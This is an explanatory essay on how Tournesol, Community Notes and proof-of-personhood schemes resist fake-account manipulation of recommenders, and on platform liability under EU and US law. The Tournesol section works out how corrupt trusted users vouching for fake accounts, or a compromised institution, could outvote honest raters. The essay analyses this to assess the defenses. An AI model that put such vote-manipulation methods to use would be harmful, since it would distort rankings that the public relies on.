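Hoang and colleagues report no attack on Tournesol. This is weak evidence that its defenses work, because a bot farm has little reason to attack a site that reaches a few thousand people. If YouTube adopted Tournesol's scores, bot farms would have far more reason to manipulate them.

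The small membership also affects security, because the voting rules work best on videos that many trusted people have rated. One active member wrote in *Tournesol (English)*, a forum run by users, that he had compared about 200 videos and was the only person to have rated around half of them. In some weeks of 2024, the community compared only nine or ten new videos in English. Well-known videos get more ratings, and one that ranked 209th had 136 comparisons from 47 people. Fake accounts would hold most of the votes on the many videos with only one or two raters.

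Tournesol's membership is probably also unrepresentative. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, an early post addressed partly to AI alignment researchers, told students and academics that their judgments would enter the database if they registered with an institutional address. Hoang's audience is largely French-speaking and interested in science.

The voting rules can make such a bias worse. A thousand sincere people with Gmail addresses and no vouches get the same 3 votes in total as a thousand fake accounts, so ten academics can outvote all of them. The protection has this drawback because the algorithm can't distinguish a crowd of strangers from a bot farm, so it has to either restrict both or trust both.

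### Dishonest members and compromised institutions

A verified user who sells their account or acts under threat passes every check, because the email address is real and belongs to one person. Tournesol can only limit that person's control to one vote, plus up to 4 more through the trust they pass on to others.

Two people with enough fake accounts can outvote ten honest users, even though those limits seem strict for one person. Suppose two fully trusted users each vouch for the same thousand fakes, which also vouch for one another, and all of them rate a video that ten honest, fully trusted people have rated. The two users have 2 votes, and the fakes have a combined trust of about 7.8. The extra voting rights for less trusted accounts add almost 4 more, partly because the formula counts the fakes' own trust as part of the trusted weight. In total, the attackers have nearly 14 votes against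 10.

A user who vouched for a thousand strangers would be easy to notice if anyone looked. A more discreet attack is much less effective, because the sink takes a larger share when each account gives few vouches. Ten fake accounts that vouch for one another get a combined trust of only about 1.1 from one dishonest user. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore needs many corrupt members, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

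Public ratings help researchers catch groups of fake accounts, since anyone can download the data and look for accounts that always vote together. Hoang and colleagues regard private ratings as a vulnerability because outsiders can't audit them. But public ratings also let someone who bribes a user check that the user voted as agreed. Elections use secret ballots to prevent this, but Tournesol halves the weight of users who keep their ratings private.

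A compromised institution is worse than a few corrupt members, because everyone at a trusted domain starts with a trust of 0.8. Fifty invented employees would have at least forty votes before they vouched for anyone, and fifty once they had all vouched for one another. LipschiTrust would not prevent this, because it takes the list of trusted domains as given. The intruder could also be a government. States run many of the known disinformation campaigns, and one that controls its universities could order them to issue the email addresses.

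A lot depends on who writes the list of trusted domains. Tournesol's managers choose the domains by hand and publish them, which at least lets outsiders object. For a state university in an authoritarian country, the managers must either exclude honest students or trust a government that might create fake ones. In the 2023 version, Hoang and colleagues left it to future research to find a collaborative and secure way to govern the list. Letting current members vote would be awkward, because people who are already trusted would decide whom else to trust.

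### How Community Notes handles the same problem

X, formerly Twitter, runs Community Notes, a much larger system that relies on users' judgments. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's drafts. A note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

This weakens identical fake accounts in a different way. A thousand accounts that always vote together look like one political camp, and a note needs support from outside that camp. An attacker therefore has to give some of the accounts a rating history that resembles the other side's. This takes patience, but not a university address or a corrupt insider. There have been reports of organized groups infiltrating the program.

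The requirement for agreement across camps doesn't depend on where people work, so it avoids Tournesol's bias toward institutions. Tournesol's team was interested in a similar idea, lowering the scores of divisive videos, and the 2023 version of its software estimates how much a video divides its raters. Hoang and colleagues cite Taiwan's experiment with Pol.is, an online tool that looks for statements on which opposing groups agree. Such a penalty would help against fake accounts that try to promote a contested video, but fake accounts could also vote against a good video to make it look divisive.

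Critics have also complained that Community Notes is slow. Agreement takes time, and a false post may reach most of its audience within hours, before any note appears. Tournesol can work more slowly because a good lecture on vaccines is still worth recommending a year later, but this slowness makes it poorly suited to stopping a false story that fake accounts are spreading today.

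## Verified accounts and responsibility for amplification

Tournesol sets its own voting rules, but most people get their recommendations from companies such as YouTube and TikTok. Hoang and colleagues complained in 2022 that private groups and governments mostly design and update these systems "unilaterally". Changing that would require rules on which accounts may influence a recommender and who is responsible for what it promotes.

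### Labels, influence and identification

In 2021, Hoang and colleagues wrote that they wanted proof of personhood for every active Tournesol account, but that no reliable method worked at scale. They settled for weaker evidence, which at first meant trusted email addresses and vouches. Hoang therefore defends a form of verification in which evidence of personhood determines how much an account influences what other people see. Statements by him on whether the law should impose this on large platforms are hard to find, so extending the rule to them is an inference from his work, though a natural one.

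Hoang's approach, which can be called verified influence, lets everyone post but makes the recommender learn mainly from verified people. Unverified users' clicks could still shape their own feeds. Some people who call for "verified accounts" instead want labels, so that a platform marks the accounts it has checked but still counts everyone's likes. Others want an identification requirement, under which nobody can post without showing who they are.

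An identification requirement can endanger dissidents who write under pseudonyms, as in Vietnam. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organization that defends free expression, warned that a draft decree would make social networks verify users' real identities and could expose them to the authorities. The government issued the rules that November as Decree 147, which allows only accounts verified by phone or national ID number to post or comment. A Vietnamese military unit called Force 47 already exposes the people behind critical accounts, according to Global Voices' *How Vietnam’s state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023).

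With labels, the dissident can keep writing but has no badge, so some readers may trust the posts less. With verified influence, the dissident can also keep writing, and the posts can spread if verified readers like them. But those readers need protection too, because if they fear that the police could connect their verification to their likes, they will stay unverified, and the recommender will learn mostly from people who are comfortable with the government.

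Force 47 is also a good test of how each policy would work against real people paid by a state. It has about 10,000 members, all of whom could pass an identity check honestly. Labels would make them look more credible. An identification requirement would barely hinder them, since the state that employs them also issues their identity documents. If each member ran fifty accounts, verified influence would cut the unit's votes from 500,000 to 10,000, which is still far more than the 1,551 fake accounts that inflated the Georgian post.

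Someone who buys a verification badge may not have proved anything about who they are. In November 2022, after Twitter began selling its blue checkmark for $8 a month, an impostor bought one, posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Left-wing members of the French Assemblée nationale cited impersonation on Twitter when they proposed a ban on selling verification. A paid badge does more damage if the recommender also treats it as proof of personhood, because an operator could then buy a thousand votes for $8,000 a month.

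Even an accurate verification badge shows only who someone is. *Amendement No 92* (Youssouffa, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2023) proposed making platforms delete verified accounts that spread false information, conspiracy theories or hate speech. The Assembly rejected it. The amendment would have penalized verified users for sincere mistakes but not unverified users who posted the same claims, which would have given people a good reason not to verify their accounts.

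### Ways to prove personhood

*Personhood credentials* (2024) describes how a platform can verify that a user has only one account without learning the user's name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person once and puts a digital credential on their phone. When the person joins a platform, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the credential is valid without revealing whose it is.

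The phone can also combine a secret number in the credential with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym:

pseudonym = *H*(secret, platform)

*H* is a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on YouTube, so YouTube would notice an attempt to open a second account. The person gets a different pseudonym on TikTok, and the companies can't link the two pseudonyms. This would protect the dissident's readers much better than giving each platform a passport scan.

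But the platform can't use the mathematics to check whether the issuer was honest. A government that invents 50,000 citizens can give each of them a valid credential, and the privacy protections for real citizens make the invented ones harder to find. Tournesol has the same problem if a university creates fake employees. A platform could limit how many credentials it accepts from each issuer, but then somebody has to decide how many people each country really has online.

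The issuer also has to check people somehow, and each method shuts out a different group.

| Method | Risk to privacy | Whom it excludes | How someone can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | The issuer learns the person's legal name | People without papers | A state issues false identities |
| Biometric scan | Nobody can replace a leaked iris pattern | People who refuse a scan or live far from a scanner | Someone enrolls and hands over the credential |
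| Vouching | Vouches reveal who knows whom | Newcomers and isolated people | Members sell vouches |
| Attendance in person | Others see who attends | People who can't travel or get time off | Participants sell what they receive |

Government ID is the easiest method to extend to a whole country, but the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. World, a company formerly called Worldcoin, photographs people's irises and checks that no earlier user has the same pattern. It announced in July 2024 that it had verified 6 million people. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for their scans because this could compromise their free consent.

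Tournesol's vouching belongs to a family of methods, reviewed in *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2020), that partly replace a central authority with people's judgments of one another. Proof of Humanity, a system cited in *Personhood Credentials* (2025), combines vouching with a video of the applicant. This makes fakes harder to create, but the video would be a serious problem for a dissident.

For proof of personhood, Hoang and his co-authors cited a 2017 paper by Borge and colleagues, whose method requires people to attend an event in person. Everyone enters a venue before the doors close, and each person receives one token on the way out. Participants don't have to give their names, and they can't attend two events at once. If a country held all its events on the same day, it would have a list of anonymous tokens, at most one per participant. This is probably the best of the four methods for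 privacy, but it's hard to imagine billions of people attending these events regularly.

### Identities for rent

All four methods show that a real person was present at the check, but not who controls the account a month later. There is good evidence that people sell or rent out verified accounts.

In 2023, cryptocurrency news sites reported that dealers were offering World credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for about $30. The iris scans had worked as designed, since each credential came from a different person, but buyers then took control of the credentials.

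Idena, a cryptocurrency network, makes its members solve puzzles at the same time so that nobody can take the test twice. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that operators had still gathered large pools of real people, who passed the tests while the operators controlled the accounts and took much of the reward. This is stronger evidence than the dealers' advertisements because it comes from the network's own records. But Idena paid its members for verification, and the incentive to run such pools may be weaker on a platform that pays nothing.

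Accounts are also traded for political purposes. In March 2019, before Ukraine's presidential election, the country's security service released a video in which a man confessed that Russian handlers had told him to find Ukrainians willing to sell or rent out their Facebook accounts. He was in custody, so his confession isn't firm evidence, but the method he described is simple and would get around any check made when the account was opened.

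Operators can also hire people who hold the accounts in their own names. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told i3, a French research institute, about firms that pay workers, mostly in poorer countries, a few cents per message to post false statements. In Vietnam, Meta found a network that relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts to file hundreds or thousands of complaints against activists, according to Open Development Mekong's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Verification would have removed the duplicates but not the authentic accounts.

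Verification still helps despite these cases, because it makes fake accounts more expensive. University of Cambridge researchers found that, over the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of $0.26 to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check with an American phone number, and $4.93 with a Japanese one. At the American price, 1,551 accounts would cost about $400. At $30 per credential, they would cost about $46,500, and the operator would have to pay again whenever the platform caught the accounts. A state can easily afford that for an election, but it's a lot to spend on likes for one post. Renting credentials also involves hundreds of people who might talk to a journalist.

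Verified influence therefore works best against cheap mass manipulation. To limit rented accounts, a platform would still have to look for people who always act together and perhaps ask them to prove their personhood again from time to time.

### The case for responsibility

Verification would make the data more reliable, but a platform could still promote harmful material because such material keeps people watching. Advocates of responsibility for amplification distinguish hosting a post from promoting it. A library that mails a pamphlet to ten thousand homes, instead of just keeping it on the shelf, has chosen both the pamphlet and its readers, so it should answer for that choice.

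*Les algorithmes des plateformes*, from France's national library school, Enssib, applies this distinction to software. Moderation algorithms look for content that breaks the law or the platform's rules, while recommendation algorithms rank the rest. It cites the researcher Romain Badouard, who holds that platforms decide who gets exposure more than who may speak. The two functions overlap somewhat, since moderators can also leave a post online and quietly make it harder to find.

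The Rathenau Instituut's *Scrollend naar de stembus* (2026), written for a committee of the Dutch parliament, compares recommender systems to a megaphone that amplifies whatever holds people's attention. The operator of fake accounts can make a post look popular, but the platform has chosen to show popular posts to more people.

Hoang makes part of this argument himself. In a 2019 interview excerpted in Kaufmann's *L'attention est devenue le nouveau pétrole* (2019), he said that some digital companies pursued attention instead of profit, and gave Instagram as the typical example. He was wrong to say that Instagram had no business model, since Bloomberg reported that it earned around $20 billion from advertising that year. But his main point still holds, because the company chose attention as its goal and advertising turned it into profit. The German research institute WIK makes that link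 in a 2026 paper, which describes ranking by engagement as a gatekeeper that favors polarizing and emotional content, and advertising as what funds it.

Hoang's best-documented remedy is collective control. His book with Fourquet carries the line "Une transition numérique démocratique est possible" ("a democratic digital transition is possible"), and with Tournesol he is trying to show how people could choose a recommender's goals together. He may well favor legal liability too, but it is hard to find a statement from him on what a court should make a platform pay for, and to whom. Others defend the legal argument, including Sun (2023), who holds in *Regulating Algorithmic Disinformation* that recommendation algorithms drive the spread of disinformation.

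### Objections to liability

The main American objection is that ranking is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a platform that selects and arranges posts to a newspaper editor, whose choices the First Amendment protects from government interference. The Court left open whether this covers a feed that responds only to what users do. Hoang worries about a similar feed, in which fake accounts provide much of the behavior it responds to and nobody at the company has a message to express.

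Defenders of liability can also accept the comparison with newspapers. A newspaper has a constitutional right to choose its articles, but it can still lose a libel suit over one of them. Constitutional protection for ranking would limit which laws a legislature can pass, but platforms could still be liable for some harms. This reply comes from the legal debate, not from Hoang.

The objection that liability leads to over-removal is harder to answer. A platform earns very little from any single post, so if one post in a thousand might bring a lawsuit, the cheapest policy is to suppress every post that resembles it. Hostile groups would exploit this through coordinated mass reporting. A French official report published by Vie publique lists mass reporting among the techniques of information manipulation, and the Vietnamese network used it against activists. Such campaigns would succeed more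 often if each complaint also carried a legal threat.

A platform could stop recommending a doubtful post without deleting it, but the author could still lose most of the audience. If 70% of views come from recommendations, as a YouTube executive said in 2018, a video that would have had 100,000 views might get 30,000. An independent journalist could lose their livelihood this way even if the platform never removed a video.

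Critics also point out that every feed must put something first. Even a chronological feed gives the most exposure to whoever posts most often, which helps bot farms. Hoang's work addresses this objection through Tournesol, which also ranks videos, but does so by what people say deserves a wide audience and makes its code public. Since some ranking is unavoidable, the goal of the ranking and who chooses that goal become more important.

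In *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, Alombert (2024) discusses recommendation by citizens and the unbundling of social networks, which would separate services that platforms now provide together. A user could stay on YouTube and get recommendations from Tournesol, a newspaper or a library. Tournesol's browser extension already does this on a small scale, but YouTube could break it by redesigning its page. Unbundling would give outside recommenders a right of access, and each would then need its own defense against fake accounts.

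### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits hosting companies' liability and places separate duties on the largest platforms. Under Article 6, a company isn't liable for illegal material that users store with it unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Recommending the material doesn't automatically remove this protection. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a case under the earlier rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatic recommendations don't by themselves show that YouTube knew about specific illegal videos. A company can lose the protection if it plays a more active role, as the court ruled in a 2011 case about eBay.

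Even if Europe removed the liability shield for everything a platform recommends, the change would do little about most disinformation, because a great deal of it is legal. For example, a fake account that praises a candidate breaks a platform's rules, but the content of its posts usually gives nobody grounds to sue.

The duties on systemic risk come closer to what Hoang wants. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, among other things. In that assessment, they must consider their recommender systems and any manipulation through inauthentic use or automation. Changing a recommender is one of the remedies listed in the law. A platform could therefore meet part of this duty by giving less weight to likes from unverified accounts, although the DSA doesn't require this.

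One speaker at a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale compared letting platforms assess their own risks to asking Monsanto to evaluate glyphosate, the weedkiller it makes. The comparison leaves out the annual independent audit and the European Commission's power to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the platform pays the auditors and writes the first assessment, so it has a lot of control over how everyone else sees the problem.

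The Commission's case on the Romanian election tests these duties. On December 17, 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to address the risks from paid political content and from coordinated or automated accounts manipulating its recommender. The Commission needs to show that TikTok's precautions were inadequate, but it does not need to prove that Russia ran the campaign or that TikTok changed the result. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision, and the case was still open in February 2026, when the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on a separate issue, its addictive design.

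The Commission ruled on badges sooner, fining X €120 million on December 5, 2025, in its first finding that a platform had broken the DSA's rules. It found that X deceived users about accounts by selling its "verified" checkmark to anyone without meaningfully checking who they were. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

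This decision concerns only labels. The Commission noted that the DSA doesn't require platforms to verify users, but forbids them to claim they have when they haven't. X could comply by renaming the badge and still count likes from unverified accounts as before. The Commission has looked at X's recommender separately, and widened that investigation in January 2026.

### American law

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. For years, judges also applied it to recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook was protected even when its algorithms recommended content from Hamas, because arranging other people's posts is part of what publishers do.

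The appeals court in Philadelphia took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024, the American ruling that comes closest to distinguishing hosting from amplification. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. The judges relied on *Moody*, decided about eight weeks earlier, and reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, its recommendations are its own speech. Section 230 therefore did not protect them, in the judges' view, because it covers only liability for the speech of others. They added that TikTok might have looked more like a passive host of videos if Nylah had searched for the challenge herself.

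The *Anderson* ruling removed one defense and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether TikTok was responsible for the death. It binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. In February 2025, the appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states took the opposite view of that defense in *M.P. v. Meta*, a case about whether Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The Supreme Court had declined to settle the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023.

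The reasoning in *Anderson* also helps platforms, because if recommendations are a company's own speech, the company can invoke the First Amendment against a law that dictates what it recommends. Nylah's mother could base her claim on a death and on ordinary rules about negligence and dangerous products, but a voter who saw a post that fake accounts had made popular would find it much harder to sue. American law protects most false political speech, and the voter would struggle to prove any personal injury. A rule about which accounts a recommender may count might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily, since it wouldn't depend on what anyone had said, but a platform could still argue that the rule interferes with its editorial choices.
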